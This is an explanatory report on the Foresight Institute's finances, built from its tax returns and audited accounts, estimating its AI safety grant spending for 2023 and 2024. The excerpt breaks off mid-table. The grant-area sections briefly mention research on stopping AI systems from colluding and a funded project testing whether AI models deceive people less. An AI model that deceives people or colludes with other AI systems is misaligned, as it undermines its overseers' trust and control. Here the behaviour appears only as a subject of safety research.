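# The Foresight Institute's finances and AI safety spending, from its Form 990 tax returns

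## The Foresight Institute and what its tax returns disclose

The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco charity that promotes new technologies through grants, prizes, fellowships, workshops and conferences. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to focus on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build materials and devices atom by atom. Foresight now also covers longevity, neurotechnology, space and artificial intelligence, and since 2023 it has made grants for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

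The Foresight Institute is a small organisation that has grown fast in recent years. In 2024 it took in $9,356,634 and spent $3,749,519, according to *The Foresight Institute*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity tax returns. Its revenue in 2020 was about $500,000. The database draws on Form 990, the public return that larger US charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Foresight has never reported AI safety as a separate programme on that form, so anyone who wants to know how much it spends on AI safety has to work it out from grant lists and its audited accounts.

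### People and programmes

As of November 2026, Peterson is back in charge of Foresight as interim president, according to the staff page of its website, Foresight Institute's *About*. Allison Duettmann, who joined in 2015, was president and CEO until October 2026 and now sits on the board, according to Foresight Institute's *People / Allison Duettmann*. Foresight credited her with co-initiating its AI Safety Grant Program in an earlier version of that biography, online in June 2026.

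The Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology, one for experiment and one for theory, date from 1993. Foresight added the Norm Hardy Prize, for usable computer security, in 2023. Its Fellowship began in 2017, and a Foresight newsletter describes it as a one-year programme for scientists, engineers and innovators. Foresight also runs standing groups in molecular machines, health extension, computing and AI, neurotechnology and space. Their members meet online every month to develop projects that governments, philanthropists or investors might fund. Topics at the 2024 in-person workshops included the design of nanomachines, the governance of space, and cryptography and security for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

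Deciding whether a workshop on AGI and cryptography or a prize for computer security counts as AI safety takes judgement, and would even if Foresight's books were perfectly detailed.

### The parts of Form 990 that matter

According to ProPublica, a tax-exempt organisation must file the full Form 990 if it has at least $200,000 in revenue or at least $500,000 in assets. Smaller organisations can file a shorter version. Foresight has filed the full form for every year since 2013.

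The revenue statement separates gifts from fees, investment income and gains on the sale of assets. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, which reproduces the 2024 return nearly line by line, lists $8,006,985 in contributions and $575,642 in conference and event income for that year. The expense statement divides costs by type, such as salaries, travel or legal fees, and by the three functions that the IRS recognises: programmes ($3,121,660 in 2024), management ($445,194) and fundraising ($182,665). It does not divide them by field of work, such as longevity or AI.

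Three of the rows are for grants. In 2024 Foresight gave $778,845 to US organisations, $93,500 to individuals in the US and $596,000 to recipients abroad. The return lists the total, $1,468,345, as grants paid. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) counts awards, prizes, stipends and fellowships as grants, along with research grants, but not salaries or payments to contractors who mainly serve the charity's own needs. A Feynman Prize therefore counts towards the same total as an AI safety grant, but the cost of running an AI safety workshop does not.

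Foresight's tax return and audited accounts both use accrual accounting, which records a grant when the charity commits to it. If Foresight promises a US researcher money over two years, the IRS expects the first year's return to include the present value of the whole promise.

Schedule I lists US grants. A charity must name each US organisation that received more than $5,000 from it in the year, with the amount and the purpose. For individuals, the schedule gives only the type of assistance, the number of recipients and the total. In 2024 Foresight named eleven organisations, and their grants add up to exactly $778,845, so the $5,000 threshold left out no organisations that year. The purpose column is less useful, although the IRS tells charities to avoid general terms such as "scientific" in it. The Siviq copy shows that Foresight wrote "Research grant" for nine of the eleven recipients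 and "General purpose" for the other two. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, has the same description as the University of Pennsylvania.

Schedule F covers activity outside the United States. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Annual Reporting Requirements*, a charity completes it if its income or spending abroad was more than $10,000, and gives details of grants above $5,000. The schedule for a grant to an individual depends on where the person lives, regardless of citizenship, so a grant to an American living in Berlin goes on Schedule F. The schedule also includes grants made through a US organisation to a designated foreign recipient.

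Form 990 does not require charities to name the foreign organisations they fund. The IRS dropped that requirement when it redesigned the form for tax year 2008, citing safety and security in *Schedule F, Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2007). It expected to keep this format until it had authority to redact the names from the public copy. A draft of the *2008 Schedule F (Form 990) Instructions* (2008) extended the exemption to the grantees' tax numbers. The rule makes sense for a charity that funds dissidents, but it also means that Foresight's 2024 return does not identify the recipients of $596,000 in grants. Including grants to individuals, grants to unnamed recipients total $689,500, a little under half of all grants paid.

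Three more schedules concern income:

- Schedule M covers gifts other than cash. Foresight reported $4,519,337 of them in 2024 and put nearly all of it under "other". The audited accounts settle what "other" was. Take away $10,797 of listed securities and the remainder, $4,508,540, matches to the dollar the accounts' figure for donated cryptocurrency.
- Schedule A is where an organisation gives its IRS reason for counting as a public charity, which in Foresight's case rests on the share of its support that comes from the general public.
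- Schedule B is the list of large donors. A charity of Foresight's type must still give the IRS their names, as ECFA's *Reporting Donors on Schedule B of Form 990* explains, with thresholds of $5,000 or 2% of all contributions.

The public can see the names of donors listed on Schedule B only if the filer is a private foundation or political organisation, and Foresight is neither. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) exempt names and addresses from public inspection but require the charity to make everything else available, including the amount of each contribution. However, the electronic copy on Siviq has "RESTRICTED" in place of the amount too, so its Schedule B shows only that Foresight had at least one large donor.

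### Why no line gives AI safety spending

AI safety spending would most naturally appear in Part III, where a charity describes its programmes and reports the cost of each. Tides Foundation's *Form 990* (2024), an unrelated charity's return, has the standard layout, with lines numbered 4a to 4e. A charity that ran AI safety grants and nanotechnology as separate programmes could give each its own line and total.

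In 2024, Foresight reported all $3,121,660 of its programme expenses in a single entry. The entry's description lists year-long strategy groups, two flagship events, four technical workshops, the Feynman and Norm Hardy prizes, and a Fellowship supporting "over 40 innovators". AI appears once, as "compute (AI/cyber)" in a list of workshop subjects. The description does not mention the AI safety grants, although grants of all kinds made up 47% of those expenses.

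The 2023 return was only slightly more detailed. Foresight split its programmes into two entries that year, with about $2.3 million for "technology programs" and $22,300 for fellowships and prizes. Impala's *The Foresight Institute* reproduces the text of both entries. Foresight paid $856,909 in grants in 2023. Nearly all of that must be included in the larger entry, but its text describes groups and workshops and doesn't mention making grants. Someone who read only Part III for those two years would not learn that Foresight had an AI safety grant programme.

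A reader can estimate part of the AI safety spending by looking up each US organisation the return names and deciding what it works on. This method doesn't cover foreign recipients or individuals, or the workshops, whose costs the return combines with those of every other event.

### What the audited accounts add

The Foresight Institute's audited accounts for 2024 cover the same twelve months as its tax return. They list an expense of $1,521,588 for an "AI Safety Program". The notes to the accounts also break down the charity's restricted funds (money that donors allow it to spend only on a named purpose or after a set time) by purpose, including AI safety. The return gives only the total.

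The accounts have a gap of their own, since they contain no line for grants. Neither document contains the other's most useful number.

| 2024 | Form 990 | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9,356,634 | $9,607,784 |
| Total expenses | $3,749,519 | $3,749,518 |
| Programme expenses | $3,121,660 | $3,109,622 |
| Salaries, payroll taxes and benefits | $981,991 | $841,411 |
| Event expenses | $548,278 | $610,730 |
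| Travel | $96,825 | $34,372 |
| Grants paid | $1,468,345 | no such line |
| AI Safety Program | no such line | $1,521,588 |

Total expenses in the two documents match to within a dollar of rounding, so both describe the same spending. They sort it differently because the IRS fixes most of the rows on Form 990, while a charity can largely choose the labels in its own accounts. A grant to an AI safety researcher in California goes under grants to individuals in the US on the return, but would most naturally fall under the AI Safety Program line in the accounts. A Feynman Prize counts as a grant on the return, while the accounts have a separate line for awards.

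Foresight reported $62,453 of programme travel on its return. Its accounts list no programme travel, but they show event expenses $62,452 higher than on the return. Foresight very likely recorded the same costs as travel on the return and as event expenses in the accounts.

Pay is harder to reconcile. The figure on the return is $140,580 higher than the one in the accounts, and part of the difference may come from how Foresight classified the pay of Beatrice Erkers, then chief operating officer. Foresight counted her $160,721 as officer compensation on the return, and the same amount appears on Schedule F as spending in Stockholm. The accounts may include her pay under contract services, which total $393,759, compared with $153,942 on the closest line of the return. Her pay is about $20,000 more than the $140,580 difference, so there must be another discrepancy as well.

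Two items explain the entire difference between revenue in the 2024 audited accounts and on the tax return. The audited figure includes $256,150 of unrealised gains, the rise in value of investments that the charity still holds, which Form 990 leaves out. Foresight also added a $5,000 grant to the return that it had identified too late for the accounts.

For AI safety, the accounts are therefore a better guide to the total, while the return better shows who received the money. In both, Foresight Institute reports payroll separately and divides it among programmes, management and fundraising, but not by field. Those payroll totals include the salaries of staff who choose AI safety grantees or organise AI workshops, but no published figure separates them out.

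### When the figures appear

Foresight's financial year ends on 31 December, so its return is due in mid-May. A charity can get an automatic six-month extension, to mid-November, by filing a standard form. Tulsa Community Foundation (2024), another unrelated charity, included a copy of that form with its own return. Foresight's accounts for 2024 were ready on 23 October 2025, and Duettmann signed the return on 13 November, the day Foresight filed it.

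On the same timetable, the Foresight Institute would have filed its 2025 return with the IRS in November 2026. On 21 November, the latest return and audit on its website were still those for 2024, so the newest public figures cover a year that ended almost two years ago.

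## 2010 to 2022: a small nanotechnology charity begins to grow

Between 2010 and 2020 the Foresight Institute spent about $3.43 million, less than it spent in 2024 alone. Its revenue stayed below $515,000 in each of those years except 2013. Revenue tripled in 2021 and rose by another half in 2022. Foresight took in about $4.0 million in those two years, slightly more than in the previous eleven years combined. It had not yet started making AI safety grants.

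The figures in this table come from ProPublica.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $136,880 | $131,233 | $322,001 |
| 2011 | $155,235 | $155,161 | $300,237 |
| 2012 | $182,511 | $150,780 | $342,830 |
| 2013 | $814,135 | $209,328 | $933,569 |
| 2014 | $223,038 | $308,229 | $837,061 |
| 2015 | $173,114 | $255,901 | $739,291 |
| 2016 | $278,578 | $403,089 | $655,735 |
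| 2017 | $454,996 | $453,107 | $713,081 |
| 2018 | $430,270 | $479,059 | $565,755 |
| 2019 | $512,846 | $478,215 | $734,239 |
| 2020 | $501,957 | $402,505 | $980,050 |
| 2021 | $1,599,886 | $1,048,841 | $1,763,010 |
| 2022 | $2,404,522 | $1,966,829 | $1,919,262 |

The yearly change in net assets differs from revenue minus expenses, mainly because it also includes unrealised gains and losses on investments. In 2022, for example, Foresight had a surplus of $437,693, but its net assets grew by only $156,252 because its investments lost $180,568 in value and it wrote down an intangible asset by $100,873.

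### The exceptional year of 2013

Foresight received $761,037 in contributions in 2013, up from $175,803 the year before. Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year names no donor and gives no reason for the jump. Unrestricted net assets rose by about $576,000 and restricted ones by only about $14,000, so the donors seem to have attached few lasting conditions. Foresight also reported receiving no more than $25,000 in non-cash gifts, so nearly all of the money arrived as cash.

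Schedule A, the public-support schedule, shows the most that any one person could have given directly. The charity adds up each donor's gifts over five years and reports whatever exceeds 2% of its total support. For 2009 to 2013 that threshold was about $27,400, and the excess for all donors together was $261,590. Even if the whole excess came from one donor, that person gave at most about $289,000 in five years, less than half of the 2013 increase. So either several people gave large sums, or some of the money came through another public charity, whose gifts are exempt from the 2% rule. A gift from a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) would normally qualify for that exemption.

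Foresight saved most of the money. Its savings and temporary cash investments rose from $8,080 to $653,980 during 2013. It then ran deficits in four of the next five years, and by the end of 2018 its net assets had fallen to $565,755.

The 2013 return is also the best available guide to what the nanotechnology work cost when it was nearly all that Foresight did. Foresight divided its programme expenses of $166,908 into four entries:

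| Programme in 2013 | Expenses |
|---|---|
| Conferences and public education | $79,091 |
| Policy research and education | $44,036 |
| Prizes | $22,528 |
| Other, with no description | $21,253 |

The conference that year had several dozen speakers on nanotechnology, and the education work focused on molecular manufacturing. The policy work covered "emerging transformative technologies" in general, but the only specific activity Foresight listed under it was a seat on the American advisory group for international nanotechnology standards. If all of the policy work counts as nanotechnology, the nanotechnology programme cost at least $145,655, and it can't have cost more than $166,908. Neither AI nor longevity appears in the descriptions.

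Foresight had no employees in 2013. It paid Christine Peterson, listed as past president, $10,000 for work averaging 20 hours a week, and it spent $57,604 on contractors and $18,194 on premises. The president, Paul Melnyk, was unpaid.

### The Feynman Prizes and the fellowship

Foresight named its best-known prizes after the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" many nanotechnologists regard as the start of their field. Foresight gave the first to Charles Musgrave of the California Institute of Technology in 1993, for computer modelling of atomically precise manufacturing. It gave one prize every two years until 1997, when it switched to the current two a year. A panel that changes each year, made up largely of former winners and other academics, is mainly responsible for choosing the winners.

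The Foresight Institute has a good record of recognizing important work early with its prizes. It points to David Baker, who won a Feynman Prize in 2004 for work on protein design software and a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The prizes are also cheap. Of the $22,528 that Foresight spent on prizes in 2013, $21,001 went to the winners. Three people in the United States shared $11,000, and one person in Austria received $5,000. Two people in Switzerland and one in Germany received about $1,667 each, which looks like a single $5,000 prize split three ways. It was probably the 2012 prize for experiment, which three researchers shared for work at IBM's Zurich laboratory. The experimental prize was still $5,000 in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Child of Foresight Institute* (2026), a database entry for that award.

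In 1995 Foresight announced a much larger award, the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, for the first people to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale device that adds 8-bit numbers. The prize is more than Foresight's total expenses in 2013, and it has never been paid. Foresight still wrote in its 2022 return that the prize "will be awarded".

The Foresight Fellowship, which began in 2017, was broader from early on. In its 2022 return, Foresight described it as support for ten innovators working on molecular machines, longevity, AI, neurotechnology, space and "cyberspace". It has grown since then, and Foresight Institute's *Focus Areas / Longevity Biotechnology* now lists seven fellows a year in longevity alone. Foresight does not list a separate cost for the fellowship in any of these returns. The 2021 grants suggest that much of the support may not have been cash.

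### Where the 2021 grants went

Foresight paid $453,540 in grants in 2021, more than its total expenses in 2020. That was a surprising amount for a charity whose regular prizes were $5,000 each, and it came two years before the AI safety programme.

Nearly all of Foresight's 2021 grant money went to the AI Objectives Institute. Intellispect, a database of charity returns, lists a grant of $436,500 to the institute for "general sponsorship" and one of $6,040 to The Alliance for Longevity. Both appear on a page about the 2022 return, but Foresight's grants that year totalled only $109,058, so they must belong to another year. They match the 2021 total exactly if Foresight also gave $11,000 to individuals. Two Feynman Prizes of $5,000 each would account for $10,000 of that.

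The money for the AI Objectives Institute almost certainly came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds a great deal of AI safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Tallinn and other donors. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Tallinn as the source of $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, with Foresight as the "receiving charity". The fund warned that some of the listed grants might not go ahead, but $436,500 is exactly 90% of $485,000, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

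In this common arrangement, an established charity accepts donations for a new project that lacks charitable status, and often keeps a percentage as a fee. The AI Objectives Institute was new in 2021 and got its nonprofit status only in 2024, according to *Ai Objectives Institute*, its page on the donation site Every.org. By the first half of 2023, Tallinn's support for the institute was going through another charity, the Goodly Institute, instead of Foresight, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants shows.

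The $48,500 gap may be a 10% fee. But Foresight gave the AI Objectives Institute another $35,063 in 2022. If that came out of the same donation, Foresight passed on about 97% of the money and kept $13,437.

The $436,500 grant is better treated as Tallinn's giving than as the start of Foresight's own AI safety programme, mainly because Tallinn seems to have chosen the recipient. It also counts as AI safety spending only in a broad sense. The AI Objectives Institute describes its goal as ensuring that people can thrive in a world of "rapidly deployed, extremely capable AI systems", but it had no plans for technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside them), except as part of its work on combining social and technical systems. Eckersley, who co-founded the institute, described it in *Peter Eckersley's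 homepage* as working on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism".

Without this money, Foresight's growth in 2021 was smaller but still large. Its revenue would have been about $1.11 million without the $485,000, more than twice the 2020 figure, and its expenses would have been about $612,000 without the grant, up by roughly half.

### Growth in Foresight's own work in 2022

Grants fell by about three quarters in 2022, yet total expenses nearly doubled. Siviq's copy of the 2022 return has the main categories for both years:

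| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | $453,540 | $109,058 |
| Salaries and benefits | $241,112 | $563,939 |
| Other expenses | $354,189 | $1,293,832 |
| Total | $1,048,841 | $1,966,829 |

Foresight had eight employees in 2022. It paid its president, Allison Duettmann, $165,461 that year, compared with $90,750 in 2020. Events cost $412,394 but brought in $872 of conference income, so gifts must have paid for nearly all of them, unless Foresight recorded ticket sales as contributions. The largest expense line, $429,984, was more than a fifth of the year's spending and is labeled only "Other Direct Program Expenses".

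Contributions were $2,382,693 in 2022, or 99% of revenue. They included one non-cash gift of $372,881. Foresight did not report what the gift was, but listed it under "other" and valued it at its trading price. It was most likely cryptocurrency, since Foresight's "other" gifts in 2024 were cryptocurrency.

The growth does not seem to have depended on one very rich person. On Schedule A, the amounts by which donors exceeded the 2% threshold totaled $638,637 for the five years to 2022. By the same reasoning as for 2013, no individual can have directly given more than about $746,000 over that period, while contributions in 2021 and 2022 alone came to $3.9 million. Someone could have given more through other public charities, since those gifts are exempt here too.

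### The 2022 programme descriptions

By 2022 Foresight was working in five fields, and it put them all into one programme entry with a cost of $1,653,837. The description has a short passage on each:

- **Nanotechnology:** the Molecular Machines Group, for people developing atomically precise applications in energy, medicine and materials.
- **Longevity:** the Health Extension Group, which aimed to speed up work on technologies against ageing.
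- **Computing and AI:** the Intelligent Cooperation Group, whose members worked on computer science, cryptography and AI, and looked for "decentralized defenses against automated physical and digital threats".
- **Neurotechnology:** a group of researchers and entrepreneurs interested in improving cognition.
- **Space:** a group covering everything from near-term applications to long-term exploration.

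AI was therefore already part of Foresight's work before the safety grants began, and some of what the Intelligent Cooperation Group discussed would probably count as AI safety today. But it's impossible to tell how much Foresight spent on that group or any of the others. The average was about $331,000 per field, roughly twice what Foresight spent on all of its programmes in 2013, but there is no reason to think the money was split equally. Online meetings cost little and in-person workshops can cost a lot, so each field's total would depend heavily on whether it had workshops that year.

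The text is also weak evidence of what happened in 2022. Duettmann signed the return in November 2023, and the prize description includes one that Foresight launched in 2023. Other passages are nearly identical to those in the 2013 return.

A separate entry for fellowships and Feynman Prizes has a cost of $73,995, exactly the amount that Foresight gave to individuals in the United States that year, so it must leave out the staff time and events for running them. Foresight also listed all $109,058 of its grants under the main entry, which is very likely a mistake because it counts the $73,995 twice. Both 2022 Feynman Prize winners worked at American universities. If they received the usual $5,000 each, about $64,000 was left for fellows and any other awards. In 2021, almost nothing was left after the prizes, so Foresight may have begun giving its fellows money only in 2022.

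The roughly $10,000 in prizes is the only spending in 2022 that can be tied to nanotechnology with any confidence. The only identifiable longevity payment in 2021 or 2022 is a $6,040 grant in 2021. Nanotechnology's share of the budget almost certainly fell after 2013, since it went from being nearly the whole programme to one of five fields. But dollar spending on it may well have risen, because the total programme budget was ten times larger.

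## 2023 and 2024: what was spent on AI safety and on the older programmes

Foresight reported spending $1,521,588 on its AI safety programme in 2024, or 41% of its total expenses. The programme was less than a year and a half old. Most of the money went to grants, and grants of all kinds account for about three quarters of the growth in Foresight's spending between 2022 and 2024. Spending on its other programmes was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2022.

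### The grant programme and its budgets

Foresight launched its AI Safety Grants Program in August 2023 to fund three areas that it considered underexplored:

- neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a brain directly to a computer) and whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software)
- computer security and cryptography for protecting AI systems
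- safe interaction among many AI systems, including ways to stop them from colluding

At the launch, the Foresight Institute expected to grant $1 million to $1.2 million a year. In November 2024 it added a fourth area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting, and said its new budget was $1.5 million to $2 million a year.

The programme ran for only five months of 2023, which at the planned rate would have cost between $417,000 and $500,000. Foresight's grants for all purposes that year totalled $856,909, which is low compared with the announced budget but enough to cover those five months.

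Foresight Institute soon had more good applications than money. About three months after the launch, it had received more than 80 applications and made three grants. It later asked for up to $3 million on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. By then, it had funded ten projects for a total of $440,000 and wanted to fund another twelve, which had requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million altogether. It also estimated that the ten funded projects could have made good use of $2.4 million, more than five times what they got. A charity that is asking for money has an incentive to make such estimates generous, but Foresight wanted to fund more projects than it already had, which is fairly good evidence of real demand.

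### The 2023 grants

Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) lists the amounts that two of the 2023 recipients received. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö received $52,682 for Aintelope, a simulation of cooperating agents with modelled human emotions. They planned to use it to study how values form. Keenan Pepper received $70,000 to build virtual worlds in which AI agents interact. Pepper's main goal was to reproduce a theoretical result about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, using trained neural networks instead of agents written by hand in formal logic.

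The programme probably granted at most about $440,000 in 2023, the total for its first ten projects. Seven of the ten grants came after the three-month mark, so some of them may belong to 2024. Foresight could have made more grants in the last weeks of 2023, but it was short of money for them.

If that is right, AI safety accounted for about half of the grants paid in 2023, and about $417,000 went to other purposes, which are unclear. Foresight reported only $22,300 for fellowships and prizes that year. It also gave development grants to the best project proposals from its workshops, and may have passed a donor's money on to another organisation, as it did in 2021.

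### Who received the 2024 grants

US organisations received 53% of the grant money in 2024, recipients abroad 41% and individuals in the US 6%. The table compares the US organisations listed on the return (Siviq's copy) with the main list of grantees on Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* page and the institute's pages on each area.

| US organisation | Amount | Link to the AI safety programme |
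|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | Not on the main list |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | Not on the main list, but an AI safety research group |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | On the neurotechnology page |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 | Not on the main list |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | On the main list |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | On the main list |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | Not on the main list |
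| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | On the main list |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 | On the main list, as Neurotrust AI |
| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 | Unknown ("General purpose") |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 | Unknown ("General purpose") |

Five organisations in the return also appear on Foresight's own pages, and their grants total $347,116. Including FAR AI brings the total that is clearly for AI safety to $454,226. Another $294,619 went to Empiriqal, Midfield Security and Ashgro as "research grants". This was probably for AI safety too, since the accounts suggest that Foresight spent little on other kinds of research grants. The main list often gives the name of a researcher and a university or project, while the return gives the legal entity that received the money, so the same grantee could easily appear under different names.

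Matching recipients to projects takes more guesswork. Convergence Analysis is the second institution listed on Foresight Institute's *Safe multi-agent scenarios* page. The second project on the page is a web application for Intelligence Rising, a series of workshops in which people play through AI scenarios, so the Convergence grant was probably for that. The University of Pennsylvania's grant may have been seed funding for an effort to measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist there, gave a Foresight seminar in 2023 on emulating that worm's nervous system.

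The $596,000 that went abroad is harder to trace. Schedule F normally lists foreign grants by region, without naming recipients, but Siviq's copy gives regions only for two members of staff, in Stockholm and Berlin. Foresight's grantee pages list ETH Zurich, Oxford, Cambridge, University College London, the University of Surrey and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, and any of these could have received some of the money.

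One of the foreign grants in 2024 may have been over $300,000. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), a call for proposals, gives the range of its previous grants as $10,000 to over $300,000. No US organisation received more than $145,419 in 2024. If Foresight made its largest grant in 2024 and recorded the full amount that year, the grant went abroad and made up more than half of the foreign total.

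### Estimating AI safety spending in 2024

The AI Safety Program line in Foresight Institute's audited accounts is slightly larger than all grants paid. Comparing the accounts with the return shows that the line must include some costs other than grants:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants paid, for all purposes | $1,468,345 |
| Less awards, which have their own line in the accounts | $32,520 |
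| Grants other than awards | $1,435,825 |
| AI Safety Program line | $1,521,588 |
| Minimum spent on something other than grants | $85,763 |

This assumes that the awards in the accounts are the same prizes reported as grants on the return. The $85,763 is a minimum because some of the remaining grants, such as the two "general purpose" grants totalling $30,000, may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

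The extra money most likely paid for running the programme. Foresight assigned $39,282 of the line to management. In its Manifund appeal, it planned to use 20% of any new money for administration, such as evaluating applications, paying advisers and checking on grantees. If the whole programme worked that way in 2024, the line consists of about $1.22 million in grants and $304,000 in administration. AI safety grants therefore probably came to between $1.2 million and $1.4 million, which is at or above the top of the budget Foresight had announced for most of the year.

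The line probably leaves out three other costs:

- Staff time. Payroll has its own lines, and the programme share of it was $564,751. The Manifund appeal named Beatrice Erkers, the chief operating officer, and Niamh Peren, the chief of strategy, as co-directors of the grant programme, so senior staff clearly worked on it.
- Workshops. In May 2024, 60 experts met in Berkeley for two days to discuss how neurotechnology could help to align AGI, according to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment*. The cost of that workshop most likely falls under event expenses.
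- Fellowships. Some fellows work on AI safety or close to it. The 2023 group included Lewis Hammond, whose subject was cooperation among AI systems.

Nobody outside Foresight can say how much these add. If, as a rough guess, a quarter of programme payroll and a quarter of event expenses were for AI safety, the total would rise by about $294,000, to $1.8 million, or 48% of all expenses. The guess has some support. According to attendance figures in Foresight Institute's *Fund the science of the future* (2023), two workshops on AI security and brain emulation drew about a third of the people at five technical workshops in 2023. Their share of all event costs was probably lower, because those costs also include Vision Weekends, Foresight's annual festivals covering all of its fields.

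Programme expenses of about $3.1 million are an upper limit on the estimate of AI safety spending. The limit is too high to be useful because these expenses also include the nanotechnology prizes, the longevity and space groups, and every ticketed event.

### Does brain emulation count as AI safety?

The estimate uses Foresight's own definition of AI safety, which is broad enough to include both brain imaging and computer security. Few other funders would put the two in the same programme.

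Foresight argues that the human brain is the only working example of a general intelligence with human values. Software copied from a brain might keep those values and might be easier to understand than an AI system trained from scratch. Foresight also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will help people supervise AI systems that think much faster than they do. Some of this work would count as AI safety under almost any definition. For example, one project on Foresight's neurotechnology page tests whether AI models deceive people less when their internal representations of themselves and others are similar.

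But much of the area is basic neuroscience. Other projects on the same page develop silicon nanoparticles that make living brain tissue easier to image, or an X-ray method for mapping the connections in a human brain. These projects would be worth doing even if AI did not exist, but they help with AI safety only if they produce usable results before AGI arrives. That will be difficult if AGI comes soon, which is the possibility the programme is built around. Better knowledge of how brains compute could also help people build more powerful AI. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* page lists "insights into how to build more human-like AGI" among the benefits.

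In its Manifund appeal, Foresight named two likely ways for the programme to fail, one of which was that the three chosen areas would turn out not to matter for AI safety. It also invited proposals to investigate why each area might not be useful.

Including the neurotechnology projects makes more sense in a financial account, because Foresight chose them and raised the money for that purpose. Leaving them out would reduce the AI Safety Program line by at least $150,000, the combined grants to the University of Pennsylvania and Neurotrust, to about $1.37 million. The reduction could be several times larger, because universities abroad carried out some of the projects.

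Like neurotechnology, AI security is a debatable area. For example, a project by Mileva Security Labs on Foresight Institute's *Security technologies for securing AI systems* page offered training in how to secure companies' chatbots and similar services. This work is useful but only loosely connected to catastrophic risk.

### The older programmes

Foresight spent $1,627,316 on programmes outside the AI Safety Program line in 2024. The accounts divide it by type of cost:

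| Programme expenses outside the AI Safety Program line | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Events | $610,730 |
| Salaries, payroll taxes and benefits | $564,751 |
| Contract services | $243,420 |
| Website and IT | $85,608 |
| Other programme expenses | $79,347 |
| Awards | $32,520 |
| Bank fees and rent | $10,940 |

The two programme entries on the 2022 return add up to $1,727,832, about $100,000 more than the 2024 figure. The 2024 figure also includes staff time and workshops for AI safety, so spending on the older programmes very likely fell, even before adjusting for inflation. The money for AI safety did not necessarily come from the older programmes, because donors gave much of it for that purpose alone and Foresight could not have moved it to nanotechnology.

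Events were the largest of these costs, but they brought in $580,641 in 2024, or 95% of what they cost, leaving a net cost of $30,089 before staff time. In 2022, Foresight had reported almost no conference income. The accounts do not separate the four technical workshops from the two flagship events. Profits from ticketed festivals may well have paid for the workshops.

Nanotechnology and longevity have no expense line in either document. Both had their own workshops in 2023, with about 60 people at the one on molecular machines and 50 at the one on longevity. Spending on nanotechnology prizes can be no more than the total of the awards line. Foresight had hoped to raise the Feynman Prize from $5,000 to $20,000 in 2024. Two prizes of that size would have cost $40,000, more than the whole awards line, so it does not seem to have raised both. The same line would also have to cover the Norm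 Hardy Prize and any longevity prize that Foresight paid for itself.

The fellowship shrank from 76 fellows in 2023 to "over 40" in 2024. Applications for 2024 doubled while Foresight's capacity to support fellows fell, so it could accept only 9% of applicants, down from 30% the year before.

Each fellow costs Foresight little because fellows mostly get mentoring, introductions and paid travel to conferences. In late 2023 Foresight was still looking for donors so that it could give fellows small grants itself, so its payments to individuals in 2022 are less likely to have been research grants to fellows. The main cost of the fellowship is probably staff time.

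### Overhead and pay

On its 2024 return, Foresight classified 83% of its expenses as programmes, 12% as management and 5% as fundraising. The accounts give almost the same shares. Grants raise the programme share because a large grant adds to programme expenses without needing much administration. Without grants, the split is 72% programmes, 20% management and 8% fundraising, which better describes how Foresight runs its own operations.

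Executive pay has risen a lot since 2020, but more slowly than total spending. These figures are from ProPublica:

| Year | Executive pay | Share of expenses | Allison Duettmann's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $106,250 | 26.4% | $90,750 |
| 2021 | $139,700 | 13.3% | $119,500 |
| 2022 | $261,543 | 13.3% | $165,461 |
| 2023 | $342,044 | 13.0% | $216,000 |
| 2024 | $547,820 | 14.6% | $276,150 |

Duettmann's pay tripled in four years, while Foresight's expenses grew more than ninefold. The last column leaves out benefits, which added $8,285 in 2024. The executive share rose in 2024 because Foresight counted its assistant treasurer, Sherry Hull, as an executive. Hull received $102,664 and was not on the 2023 list. Without Hull, the share would have fallen to 11.9%.

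Siviq ranks Duettmann's total pay of $284,435 above that of the top officer at 75% of similar charities. It compares Foresight with charities in the $10 million to $25 million range, but Foresight's revenue was below that. Siviq probably used Foresight's gross receipts of $13.8 million, which include the full sale price of cryptocurrency and other assets. Duettmann's pay would likely rank higher among charities with similar revenue. On its return, Foresight answered "no" to the question about a formal review of the chief executive's pay.

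## Who paid, the 2024 surplus, and the plans for 2025 and 2026

One cryptocurrency gift of $4,486,088 accounts for most of the increase in Foresight's revenue from $3,557,013 in 2023 to $9,356,634 in 2024. Neither the tax return nor the audited accounts name the donor, who gave nearly all of the money for AI safety and an endowment. Foresight's spending in 2024 equalled 40% of its revenue. At the end of the year, it held $4.2 million that it could use only for purposes its donors had chosen.

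### Where the extra revenue came from

ProPublica gives the sources of revenue for both years:

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
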